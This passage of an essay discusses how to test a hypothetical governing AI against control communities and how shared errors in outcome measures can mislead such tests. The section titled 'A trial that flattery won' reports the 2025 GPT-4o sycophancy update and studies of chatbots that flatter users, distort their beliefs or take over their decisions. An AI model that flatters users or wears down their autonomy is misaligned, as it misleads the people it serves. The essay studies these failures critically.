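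Users might not mind ads much, or they might dislike them but also discover products they want. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which, because their comparison gives only the net effect, like G − B. Several of them worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, but the design is strong because Facebook chose the groups at random from a huge number of users, and the users without ads had seen almost none, apart from a few outside the newsfeed. Keeping a whole town this free of a governing AI's influence would be much harder.

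### North Karelia and Kuopio

Around 1970, middle-aged men in North Karelia, a province in eastern Finland, were dying of coronary heart disease at the highest rate ever measured. After local representatives petitioned the government, health workers started a program in 1972 to reduce smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure throughout the province. *The North Karelia Project* (Vartiainen, 2018) reports that they distributed over 100,000 leaflets in the first five years, and that housewives' associations held 344 village parties where they cooked and served healthy food.

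The neighboring province of Kuopio served as the reference area. *Change in risk factors for coronary heart disease during 10 years* (Puska, Salonen and colleagues, 1983) reports surveys of random samples of both populations. The table gives the averages for men aged 30 to 59. The net reduction is the fall in North Karelia minus the fall in Kuopio, as a percentage of North Karelia's level in 1972.

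| Men's average | North Karelia, 1972 to 1982 | Kuopio, 1972 to 1982 | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, cigars and pipes per day | 10.0 to 6.6 | 8.5 to 7.8 | 28% |
| Cholesterol (mmol/l) | 7.1 to 6.3 | 6.9 to 6.3 | 3% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 148.6 to 144.9 | 146.2 to 146.9 | 3% |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 92.1 to 86.9 | 93.4 to 89.2 | 1% |

Men in North Karelia cut their smoking much more than men in Kuopio did, but cholesterol fell by 0.8 in North Karelia and by 0.6 in Kuopio. Part of each fall came from a change in laboratory method. *Changes in risk factors explain changes in mortality from ischaemic heart disease* (Vartiainen, Puska and colleagues, 1994) reports that the 1972 method gave readings 2.4 percent higher than the 1982 method. After correction, the falls were about 0.6 and 0.4. The difference is still about 0.2 because the change of method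 affected both provinces equally.

The control therefore removed a change that had nothing to do with the program, but it would also have removed any part of the program's effect that reached Kuopio. If men's cholesterol in Kuopio fell for other reasons, such as a national interest in healthier food, and would have fallen as much in North Karelia without the program, the program lowered cholesterol in North Karelia by 0.2. If the program caused the whole fall in both provinces, its effect in North Karelia was 0.6. Puska and colleagues attributed the changes to national trends, but said that the project had clearly contributed to those trends through the mass media and other activities.

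After the first five years, the project's staff deliberately extended their work to the rest of the country. Vartiainen describes television programs, starting in 1978, in which smokers tried to quit on screen. The project's leader also campaigned for tobacco legislation, and a 1977 law banned tobacco advertising. Cholesterol and blood pressure then fell at about the same rate in different parts of Finland. Smoking trends took a few years longer to become similar. Between 1972 and 1982, the share of men who smoked fell from 51 to 36 percent in North Karelia but only from 49 to 43 percent in Kuopio. After that, the trends were similar in both places.

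By 1994, Vartiainen and colleagues were combining the data from North Karelia and Kuopio to get more stable estimates, so Kuopio no longer served as a control. In 2011, about 100 in every 100,000 middle-aged men in North Karelia died of coronary disease, down from about 690 before the project. The province had reached the national average, so comparing it with the rest of Finland in that year alone would not have revealed the decline.

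This was good for Finland, and it shows why controls are hard to keep. When a program seems to work, people elsewhere want it too. Officials in a control town might copy a governing AI's school curriculum because exam results in the neighboring town are excellent, and so also copy its neglect of free time. Kuopio's contamination was at least publicly known, whereas Kehoe did not accept that his control groups had absorbed industrial lead.

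Even without contamination, similar trends are hard to interpret. *Do cardiovascular disease prevention programs in northern Sweden impact on population health?* compares Västerbotten, a county with a prevention program, with three neighboring counties. Before the program, men's deaths from ischemic heart disease were falling faster in Västerbotten, where they had started about 19 percent higher. Afterward, they fell at about the same rate as in the other counties. A reply, *Flawed conclusions on the Västerbotten Intervention Program*, objects that this contradicts earlier evaluations and notes that mortality had fallen dramatically in both Västerbotten and its neighbors. The program may have had no effect, or the neighbors may have reduced deaths as much by other means. Västerbotten's death rate may also have already moved closer to its neighbors', leaving less room for a faster fall.

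### Who would live there?

If communities could choose whether to accept a governing AI, those that refused would differ from the rest. They might be unusually religious, rich enough to do without its help, or suspicious of outsiders. Any of these traits might also give their residents closer friendships, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the AI had weakened friendships in the communities that accepted it. North Karelia was not a typical province either, since its residents had asked for help and had more room to improve than almost anyone.

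Choosing the control at random would solve this problem at the start, but people can move afterward. Suppose two towns have 10,000 residents each. In each town, half are cheerful people who rate their lives at 80 wherever they live, and half are gloomy people who rate theirs at 60. The AI governs one town and doesn't affect anyone's rating. If 1,000 cheerful people move to the control town and 1,000 gloomy people move the other way, the control's average rises from 70 to 72 and the governed town's falls to 68. The AI then appears to have lowered its residents' ratings by 4 points. MacAskill hopes that free movement will help the best societies win out, but it also makes societies harder to compare.

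Analysts could avoid this by grouping people by where they lived at the start. Both groups would then average 70, as they should. If the AI did lower ratings by 5 points in the town that had it, the measured difference would be 4, because a tenth of each group would now live in the other town. Dividing by 0.8 would recover the true figure if the AI affected those who moved as much as those who stayed. The correction becomes less reliable as more people move.

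People can also sort themselves by leaving the study. Facebook users who strongly dislike ads may quit, so the users with ads who remain may be unusually tolerant of them. New users keep joining both of Facebook's groups, which reduces this problem, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups among either newer or older users. But even with perfectly random assignment, the people who answer a survey can differ between groups. Among users who saw the survey invitation, 3.1 percent of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4 percent of those with ads.

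### Can a control stand on its own?

A Facebook user without ads still uses a service that advertisers pay for. Removing ads for everyone would change the site's content, the products people could buy, and the prices of those products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of exempting one user while everyone else keeps seeing ads. Their estimate leaves out any effect ads have on all users at once, just as comparing regions estimates β but not γ.

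A control town would have the same problem if it bought its food and medicine from governed towns or relied on the AI for defense. Harm from the AI's neglect of friendship could spread to the control town, perhaps because its employers have to match the long working hours next door, and the difference between the towns would then understate that harm. Benefits can spread too. If the control town's hospital uses drugs that the AI developed, the AI's contribution to health will look smaller than it is.

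Cutting the town off completely would create the opposite problem, because it would show how one community manages alone. In a world where no AI governed anyone, thousands of towns would have shared laboratories and an army. If an epidemic reached the isolated town and it had no vaccine, its ratings might collapse, and people might mistake the effects of isolation for evidence that nobody can live well without the AI.

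The control would be more useful if it were a whole region, large enough to have its own universities, industry and defense. But a region would count as a single observation, and few countries could set aside more than one. An easier option is to give a control town a fixed share of the common budget and let its residents decide how to spend it. This would partly separate the effects of the AI's choices from the effects of the wealth it produces, but the town would still trade with governed towns at prices that the AI's policies helped to set.

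### How long should a control last?

Some effects take years to appear. Facebook once gave a random group of users a version of its ranking system with fewer of the terms that assess content quality, including those for clickbait. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. Anyone who ended the comparison after a month would have wrongly concluded that allowing more clickbait increases activity in the long run.

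Sigerson and colleagues base their account on a workshop with 26 experts, who thought that such reversals were rare and that published work overstates them because they are interesting. At Netflix, for example, researchers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. The size of an effect can still change a lot. When the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard, the effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

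A long-running control also needs a clear purpose. *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, reports that companies usually leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything. It advises running one only with a clear objective, for example when people may respond to a feature differently over time. The effects of a governing AI's values on friendship or childhood would justify a long comparison, since they might take a generation to appear.

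Over a generation, though, the control becomes less informative. People might try to preserve it by keeping its laws and technology unchanged. Suppose that every town's rating is 65 when the AI takes over, and that without the AI it would have risen by 0.2 points a year as people learned to live better. After 50 years, the baseline would be 75. If the governed towns are at 70 and the frozen control is still at 65, the AI appears to have raised the governed towns' rating by 5 points when it has lowered it by 5.

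A control should therefore be free to change, but then it will develop in its own way. If chance events move each town's rating up or down by about 1 point a year, independently of other towns, the gap between two towns will typically be 1.4 points after one year and 7 after 25, even if the AI has no effect. Without more controls, analysts could not tell whether a gap of this size came from chance or from a slowly growing harm.

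### One control among twenty

Suppose one of 20 communities, chosen by lot, lives without the AI as a control, and some years later it has the highest rating. If the AI had no effect, each community would be equally likely to come first, so the probability of a result at least this unfavorable to the AI would be 1 in 20. This is the one-sided p-value, and it cannot be lower, however far ahead the control is. A two-sided test, which also counts the control coming last, doubles the p-value to 1 in 10.

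This is a permutation test. *Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) describes the general method, which is to treat each unit in turn as the special one, calculate its gap from the others, and divide the rank of the real gap by the number of units. With few units, the resulting p-value is coarse. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that a unit can be statistically significant if it ranks first but not if it ranks second. Here, moving from first to second would raise the p-value from 5 to 10 percent. The paper adds that researchers sometimes claim significance whenever the unit ranks first, which is a generous standard with only ten units.

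Adding a second control helps far more than adding governed communities. There are 190 ways to choose two communities out of 20, so if both controls rank above the other 18, the p-value is 1 in 190. To get the same p-value with one control, analysts would need 190 communities. The table also gives the smallest difference that analysts would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, using the same method as for the school day. It assumes that communities' ratings vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and that analysts know that figure in advance.

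| Controls among 20 communities | Lowest possible one-sided p-value | Detectable difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0.00006 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 6.3 |

A single control could therefore reveal only a very large error. Five controls would do nearly as well as ten, and would leave 15 communities with whatever benefits the AI brings. The p-values also assume that a lottery chose the controls, giving each of the 20 communities an equal chance. That assumption fails if the control was the community that most wanted to be left alone.

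### Building a comparison from several communities

Researchers studying an unusual place often find no close match for it, but they can construct a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other places that matches its past. Suppose an AI begins governing a town with a rating of 68, and two towns without the AI are rated 60 and 72. Giving the first a weight of one third and the second two thirds produces a blend of 68. If those two towns later score 63 and 72, the blend rises to 69. A rating of 64 in the governed town would then suggest that the AI had lowered its rating by 5 points. In practice, researchers match many years of data, because a match in a single year could be luck.

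The comparison towns must be free of the AI, since a blend of towns that all share an error has it too. Once the AI governs almost everywhere, hardly any towns remain to build the blend from. But analysts could instead blend governed towns to match the control community's history before the AI arrived, and use that blend to estimate how the control would have fared under the AI. This requires only one community without the AI, but it estimates the AI's effect on that community, which may differ from its effect on the others.

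If designers can choose the control, they may prefer one whose past can be matched well to one drawn at random. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) develops this idea and notes that permuting communities is then inappropriate, so it permutes years instead. Analysts leave some years before the change out of the matching, then check whether the gaps after the change are unusually large compared with the gaps in those years. With ten years left out and five years afterward, there are 3,003 ways to choose five years from the 15, so the p-value can be far below 1 in 20. However, the test assumes that the gaps would have behaved alike in both periods if nothing had changed, which becomes less plausible as towns drift apart.

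### Letting the AI in one town at a time

People might object less to a delay than to permanent exclusion. In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge design, every community eventually comes under the AI, but they join at different times, ideally in random order. Those still waiting serve as controls for those that have joined. The table shows two towns whose ratings would have stayed at 70 without the AI. The AI lowers a town's rating by 2 points in the first year and by 10 in the second.

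| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, under the AI from year 2 | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Town B, under the AI from year 3 | 70 | 70 | 68 |

In year 2, Town B's score shows what Town A would have scored without the AI, so analysts correctly find that the AI lowered Town A's score by 2 points. In year 3 every town has the AI, and the scores fit two explanations. The AI may have lowered Town A's score by 10 points and Town B's by 2, or a recession may have lowered every town's score by 2 points, with the AI lowering Town A's by another 8 and not affecting Town B's.

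Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, prove a general version of this result. If every unit eventually receives a policy, its effects are not identified once the time since adoption is as long as the gap between the first and last adoption, unless researchers make further assumptions. If ten towns come under the AI one year apart, the gap is nine years, so the effect after nine years or more is not identified. Learning about a harm that takes 30 years to develop would require the last town to wait more than 30 years after the first, which would make it a long-term control.

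Economists traditionally analysed such data by estimating a single average effect, after allowing for permanent differences between units and for changes common to all of them. This method can give a misleading answer without any warning. For the two towns, it estimates that the AI raises ratings by 2 points, although the AI did harm in every year it governed. The error arises because the method also uses Town A as a control for Town B in year 3. Town B fell by 2 points that year and Town A by 8, so coming under the AI appears to have raised Town B's rating by 6. Averaging this with the correct loss of 2 from the year before gives a gain of 2. Borusyak and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" because they are valid only if the policy's effect does not vary.

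Avoiding forbidden comparisons can change an estimate substantially. Borusyak and colleagues used a method that avoids them to reexamine how much of their tax rebates American households spend. They estimated that households spend 25 to 37 percent within three months, while commonly used estimates run from 50 to 90 percent.

Analysts can fill the gap with an extra assumption, that the AI's first-year effect is the same in every town. They can then infer that Town B lost 2 points in year 3, that nothing else changed that year, and that Town A lost 10. But if Town B had lost 6 points in its first year, the same reasoning would put Town A's loss at 6 instead of 10. Towns that joined late may well differ from towns that joined early, since the AI has had time to change its methods and residents have seen what happened elsewhere.

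Residents may also change their behavior before the AI arrives, for example by leaving jobs they expect it to eliminate. Borusyak and colleagues show that if researchers allow for any such anticipation and every unit is eventually treated, they cannot separate a steadily growing effect from a steady trend. They then could not tell whether the AI caused a slow decline in friendship across all the towns or whether the decline would have happened anyway.

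If one town never came under the AI, researchers could identify the AI's long-run effect as long as residents did not react in advance and the other towns' ratings would, without the AI, have risen and fallen in step with that town's. Researchers can check the second assumption, called parallel trends, against the years before the AI arrived, but not for the decades afterward, when the whole estimate would depend on that one town.

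## What if every community is judged by the same wrong measure?

Deliberately varying policy and keeping control communities can create differences between towns, but people still need an outcome measure to tell which towns are doing better. A shared error can therefore be a policy error, which is a fault in what the AI does, such as closing too many hospitals, or a measurement error, which is a fault in how people judge the results. Varying the policy can expose a policy error, but not a measurement error if analysts score every town with the same faulty index.

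Shared errors and wrong measures will often occur together. A governing AI that gives too little weight to friendship may break up old neighborhoods and also design a survey that never asks about friends.

### Offsets and weights

Some measurement errors don't affect comparisons. If people in every town rate their lives 8 points too high out of politeness to surveyors, the error cancels out when we compare towns. It matters only to someone who wants to know how good life is in a town, rather than which policy is better.

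Wrong weights are more dangerous. Suppose that comfort and autonomy (people's control over their own lives) matter equally, but the index counts only comfort. The AI offers to take over residents' decisions about jobs, money and medical treatment. A town that accepts gains 5 points of comfort and loses 10 points of autonomy. It is 5 points worse off, but the index shows it as 5 points better off.

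Better experiments would make residents more confident in the wrong conclusion. They might put a result from two towns down to luck, but with 200 towns and a fair lottery, they would be almost certain that the policy helps. If they kept going in the direction the results favored, and each of four steps had the same effects, the index would rise by 20 points while life got 20 points worse. Judged by the index, a control town that had refused the policy would look backward.

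The index does not need to be perfect to avoid this. If it counts each point of autonomy as v points of comfort, the policy changes the score by

5 − 10v

The correct value of v is 1, but any value above 0.5 leads to the right decision on this policy. At 0.6 the score falls by 1 point, and at 0.4 it rises by 1 point. A small mistake in the weights can therefore reverse a close decision, but a policy that improves both comfort and autonomy raises the score whatever the weights are.

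### A trial that flattery won

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had first tried the update on a small number of users. It judged such trials by measures like thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it.

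OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. The same kind of feedback helped to train the model and to judge it, so a bias toward agreeable answers could affect both. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

The choice of measure can determine which AI does better in a randomized experiment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute and an AI's response to it, and another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. In both experiments, people who got a flattering AI rated its responses 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing, was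 28 percent lower in the hypothetical disputes and 10 percent lower in the real ones.

An analyst would choose the flattering AI based on quality ratings but the other AI based on willingness to apologize. Someone still has to decide which measure matters more. Willingness to apologize is a good sign if the person was in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues chose hypothetical disputes in which online readers had judged that the person was. The real conflicts only resembled those disputes, so some of those participants may have had little to apologize for.

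In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the trade between comfort and autonomy. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Each severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

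The ratings were different when there were signs of actual harm. Users who had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it gave much lower ratings than average, while users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average. People can complain only about harm they notice, and someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory does not feel deceived.

This evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also identified some of the harms partly by users' regret, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising. But if users had noticed and disliked the risk, we would expect lower ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found higher ones.

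### When the offset differs between groups

Even an offset cancels only if it is the same in the groups being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the rule:

error in the contrast = bₐ − b_c

Here bₐ is the measure's average error in the group with the policy and b_c is its average error in the comparison group. Overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative.

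Crayton applied this to an automatic scorer of language models' answers. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and follow-up prompts then pressed them in different ways. The scorer labeled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, its labels matched those of a separate AI rater 92 percent of the time. But on 300 matched cases, prompts expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than neutral prompts by the scorer's labels, and only 2.3 points more by the rater's, an increase small enough to be chance.

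The scorer had overstated this contrast by 7 points (95 percent confidence interval: 1.3 to 12.8), but it did not reverse any of the three contrasts that Crayton checked. The rater could also be wrong. A second AI rater gave the same 2.3 points, but Crayton points out that two AI raters can agree and both be mistaken.

A governing AI's policy could change how people answer a survey as well as how they live. Suppose 40 percent of people are lonely in the governed towns and 35 percent in the control towns. In the control towns, a tenth of lonely people hide it from surveyors. In the governed towns, AI companions keep telling residents how well they are doing, and three-tenths of lonely people say they are fine. The survey would then report 28 percent lonely in the governed towns and 31.5 percent in the control towns, so loneliness would appear 3.5 points lower under the AI when it is actually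 5 points higher.

Health surveys may have a similar problem. The economist Amartya Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that people's reports of their own illness can be extremely misleading. In India, people in Kerala lived longer than people in Bihar but reported much more illness. Sen argued that people with little education or medical care may not recognize their illnesses. Some of the difference could be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, but few would conclude from these reports that Bihar was healthier.

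### Learning to want less

People may also adjust what they want. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defines adaptive preferences as those that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, such preferences are a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being.

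Suppose the AI begins choosing everyone's job, and life ratings fall by 10 points. Residents get used to it, and half of the remaining drop disappears each year. After five years, ratings are only 0.3 points below their original level, although residents have gained no control over their work. A long trial is needed to detect harms that grow slowly, but it also gives people time to stop reporting harms they felt at once. Analysts should therefore keep the early ratings and ask why later ratings rose.

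The recovery has at least two possible explanations. Residents may have discovered that choosing a job mattered less than they thought, or they may have stopped wanting something they could not have. Their ratings would be the same in both cases. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but Breakey notes that few writers dismiss them entirely. A man who gives up hope of becoming a champion runner and takes up gardening may be wise. Overruling people's own judgments is also dangerous, because an official could ignore any resident by calling their contentment "adaptive".

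The philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefers to ask whether people can do certain centrally important things, rather than whether they are content. A measure like this would still show that residents cannot choose their jobs, even if they no longer mind. But someone has to decide which abilities to include and how much weight to give each, and those decisions could still be wrong.

### Laboratories that agree on the wrong answer

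Chemists have a well-developed way of dealing with shared measurement error. Suppose ten laboratories measure a sample containing 50 units of lead, using a method that extracts only 90 percent of the lead. They report between 44 and 46 units, with an average of 45. Their results agree closely, and an eleventh laboratory's result would probably be similar, but all of the results are about 5 units too low.

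ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2020), part of an international standard known as ISO 5725, separates these two properties. Precision is how closely independent results agree with one another. Trueness is how close the results are, on average, to the true value. The standard describes each result as a sum:

result = reference value + bias of the method + bias of the laboratory + random error

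The method's bias cancels when analysts compare laboratories, just as the shared loss did in the ten towns. To estimate the bias, they subtract an accepted reference value from the average of all the results. In the example, the average is 45 and the reference value is 50, so the bias is −5.

Adding laboratories makes the average more precise but does not improve the reference value. If the reference value is uncertain by 2 units, the estimate of the bias will be uncertain by at least 2 units however many laboratories take part. Without an accepted reference value, this part of the standard does not apply.

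ISO lists several ways to get a reference value, including using another measurement method or preparing a sample with a known content. Something like a known sample may be possible for value errors, since people could check whether the index correctly ranks historical cases on which almost everyone now agrees. An index that ranks a slaveholding society above an otherwise similar free one, for example, is faulty. This check would help find faults that resemble the wrongs people already recognize, but it would be less useful for a wrong that nobody has recognized yet.

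A second method might be to judge societies by moral argument instead of by an index. Either way, the reference value is only as good as the judgment of the people who accept it, because nobody can measure out a known amount of justice the way a chemist can weigh out 50 units of lead.

### Is our own measure likely to be wrong?

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. One of his two reasons, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also point to, is that nearly every other society has done the same, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were good. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams finds it hard to believe that ours is the first generation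 to get everything right.

A hypothetical Roman index of well-being shows how a mistake like this could survive an experiment. Suppose one city has 700 citizens whose lives rate 70 and 300 slaves whose lives rate 20, while another has no slaves and everyone's life rates 62. The slaveholding city averages 55 and the free city averages 62. But if the index counts only citizens, the slaveholding city scores higher, 70 to 62. The Romans could have repeated this comparison in a hundred cities and become more convinced that slavery was good for a city.

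Williams's other reason is that there are many ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish crime, or what we owe poor people and future generations. If we are 95 percent sure of being right on each of 15 independent questions, the chance of being right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

The 46 percent figure assumes that the questions are independent. The chance of avoiding all 15 possible mistakes would be 25 percent if they were mutually exclusive and 95 percent if they always occurred together. Williams thinks 46 percent is too generous, because a full list would be much longer and because some of the mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But one mistaken moral theory could cause several of the errors, which would make it more likely that we have avoided them all. His exact probabilities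 are illustrations, and the historical argument does not depend on them.

Both arguments assume that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Someone who thinks right and wrong are whatever a society believes they are has no reason to worry about an index that reflects those beliefs accurately. Williams gives everyone else a reason to doubt any index that people would write today, but doesn't say which weights to change.

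People can't protect themselves by making every weight cautious, either. Williams observes that many mistakes have an opposite: a country can fight too many foreign wars, or too few if it has a duty to rescue people from tyrants. Similarly, an index that gives autonomy a very high weight could lead the AI to leave people alone when they badly need help. People also can't choose a cautious weight for a harm that nobody has thought of.

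### Checking the index

One partial remedy is to use several measures and report them separately. Cheng and colleagues could see the trade-off between pleasing users and helping them because they measured both. If they had combined the results into one score, the gain in approval might have hidden the fall in willingness to apologize. People evaluating a governing AI might record residents' life ratings, their time with friends, and how many important decisions they make for themselves.

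Combining measures reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of k measures is typically off by s points and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is typically off by

s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With s = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the average of four measures is off by about 7.9 points and the average of a hundred by about 7.1. If the errors were independent, those figures would be 5 and 1. Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so five AI scorers may be little more accurate than one. A survey, a count of hours and a court record are more likely to go wrong in different ways.

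People could also ask judges from outside the system. OpenAI's testers were suspicious of an update that its users liked, and the company has since promised to let such judgments block a release even when trials with users look good. Cheng and colleagues also used outside judges. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts by people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. But they also say that their human judgments probably reflect American norms, so the readers come from the same culture as the AI and could share its errors.

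Residents of a control community could be useful judges because they have not adapted to life under the AI. However, they are used to their own way of life and may recoil from anything unfamiliar. People who have lived in both places know more, but those who chose to move may have disliked the place they left.

Making disagreement about the index public would also help. In the comfort and autonomy example, officials could publish both effects and explain that the policy is an improvement only for people who value a point of autonomy at less than half a point of comfort. Residents could then debate that judgment instead of accepting a total that hides it. This works only for things that somebody has measured, so surveys should also ask people to describe in their own words what they have lost, and let dissenters propose new measures.

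Williams recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. Communities could set an index to expire in the same way, for example every ten years. Some voters would have adapted by then to whatever the index left out, so they should be given a record of what people said they valued before the AI arrived.

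## May whole communities be assigned different policies?

Even when people trust the outcome measure, they can learn which policy is better only if towns have different policies. The earlier trial of school hours lengthened the day in half the towns and shortened it in the others, which showed that nine hours was too long. But during the trial, children in the towns with the longer day were worse off than before, and nobody had asked for their consent.

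### Can a town consent?

A patient can refuse to join a drug trial and still get ordinary treatment, but a family can't refuse its town's school day without moving away. Health researchers face this problem in cluster randomized trials, in which they assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one policy or another. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) wrote the first internationally recognized guidance on these trials, *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*. They acknowledge that some policies are so hard to avoid that people can't meaningfully refuse them.

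The statement still requires informed consent by default, including from people in the control group. An ethics committee may waive it only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. A half-hour change to the school day might qualify, but a twelve-hour school day would not. A waiver is therefore easier to justify for small changes, which take the most towns to evaluate, than for large ones that might expose an error quickly.

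A mayor or council can act as a gatekeeper, giving or withholding permission on behalf of the group. Weijer and colleagues hold that this permission counts only if the office has the authority to give it and the residents recognize that authority. Even then, it doesn't replace individual consent. We normally let proxies decide only for people who can't decide for themselves, and we expect them to know those people's values well. A town's residents can decide for themselves, and the mayor doesn't know their values that well. If a trial could substantially affect a community, the researchers should also consult its members, for example at public meetings, but they may decline the advice for good reasons.

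Researchers often assign policies to whole groups without each person's consent. *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium* compared hospital-wide policies on sedatives at 20 North American heart surgery centers. The ethics boards waived consent, and patients received a letter saying that they could keep their records out of the study. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials in which groups adopt a policy one after another. Among the trials that reported on patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, many without stating a clear reason. A Mexican trial of health insurance randomized 74 pairs of areas. Its publication mentions neither informed consent nor ethics committee review, according to BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019).

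The Ottawa Statement needs revision. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 unresolved issues found in 53 publications that discussed the statement, and an update had still not appeared by January 2026. One dispute is whether an ethics committee should review a government program that would go ahead anyway. Watson and colleagues say the committee should review only what the researchers do, such as collecting data. Weijer and Taljaard reply that the government is not acting as usual if it lets researchers draw lots to decide which provinces get the program.

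Another gap concerns bystanders, the people a trial affects who are not participants. If researchers release mosquitoes to fight dengue fever, for example, the insects may reach people outside the study. A governing AI's trials could affect many bystanders. In the earlier example of tax breaks, each town that adopted them lowered the other towns' ratings, so even a unanimous vote in one town would not show that everyone affected had agreed.

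### Do governments need permission to experiment?

Governments often change school hours, taxes and welfare payments without asking each resident, so it seems odd that they should need more permission to try a policy than to impose it. MacKay and Chakrabarti's *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* gives the example of a basic income pilot in Ontario, which guaranteed low-income participants at least $16,989 a year if they were single. Participants enrolled only after giving informed consent, yet Ontario could arguably have passed the same policy as a law without anyone's individual consent.

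MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that a government doesn't always need people's consent to experiment with policy. In their view, the basic function of consent is to protect people's right to govern their own lives. A surgeon needs your consent because you have a right to control your own body, but a hospital may compare two disinfectant soaps without asking patients, because patients have no right to choose the soap. Similarly, a legitimate government has a right to rule over matters such as welfare policy, so it may experiment on them without consent, provided that collecting the data doesn't infringe anyone's autonomy. It may not experiment with freedom of religion, which lies outside its right to rule.

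This is the best reply to the objection from consent, but many people think testing a policy differs from enacting one. In *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies*, an ethicist in Tanzania said that a government need only inform people about a new policy, but research on a policy requires ethical review and consent from both the community and the individuals. Some interviewees in Bangladesh and Germany thought that an experiment with little or no risk could follow the same rules as an ordinary policy.

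The argument also depends on whether the government is legitimate. MacKay and Chakrabarti assume that many liberal democracies have a right to rule, though they note that some philosophers deny that any existing state does. This assumption is much more doubtful for a governing AI. People who entrust it with school policy may have authorized it to choose a school day for everyone, but not to give their own children a worse one so that others can learn from the results.

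### Equal citizens under unequal laws

Even a legitimate government owes its citizens equal treatment. In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, MacKay (2020) points out that a lottery that creates a fair comparison also decides who gets benefits such as cash transfers, housing vouchers or smaller classes. He argues that governments may use lotteries only if they still meet their duties to everyone, inside and outside the experiment. They probably owe all residents the same minimal level of health care and personal security, which could rule out many trials. But MacKay thinks lotteries can still be permissible, for example when researchers are unsure which policy is better.

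He also argues that governments may have a duty to run experiments, because their policies often fail to deliver what they owe people. In Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers offered a random group of families with housing vouchers extra help to move to neighborhoods where poor children tend to do better later in life. Of the families who received the help, 54 percent moved to such a neighborhood, compared with 14 percent of the others. If officials had treated all the families alike, they would not have learned of this way to give poor children fairer chances.

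Giving every community the same policy isn't automatically fair either. In the earlier example, closing every small hospital did the most harm in towns with many old people, so the same rule left those towns less protected than others. This doesn't justify adding further inequality by assigning policies by lot.

Since March 2003, Article 37-1 of the French constitution has allowed laws and regulations to include experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. Under similar limits, Article 72 lets local authorities depart from national rules, except where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right are at stake. In 2004 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, confirmed that Parliament may use Article 37-1 to depart from equality before the law when testing a measure that might later be extended to everyone. Parliament must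 define the purpose and conditions of the experiment precisely enough and respect the rest of the constitution.

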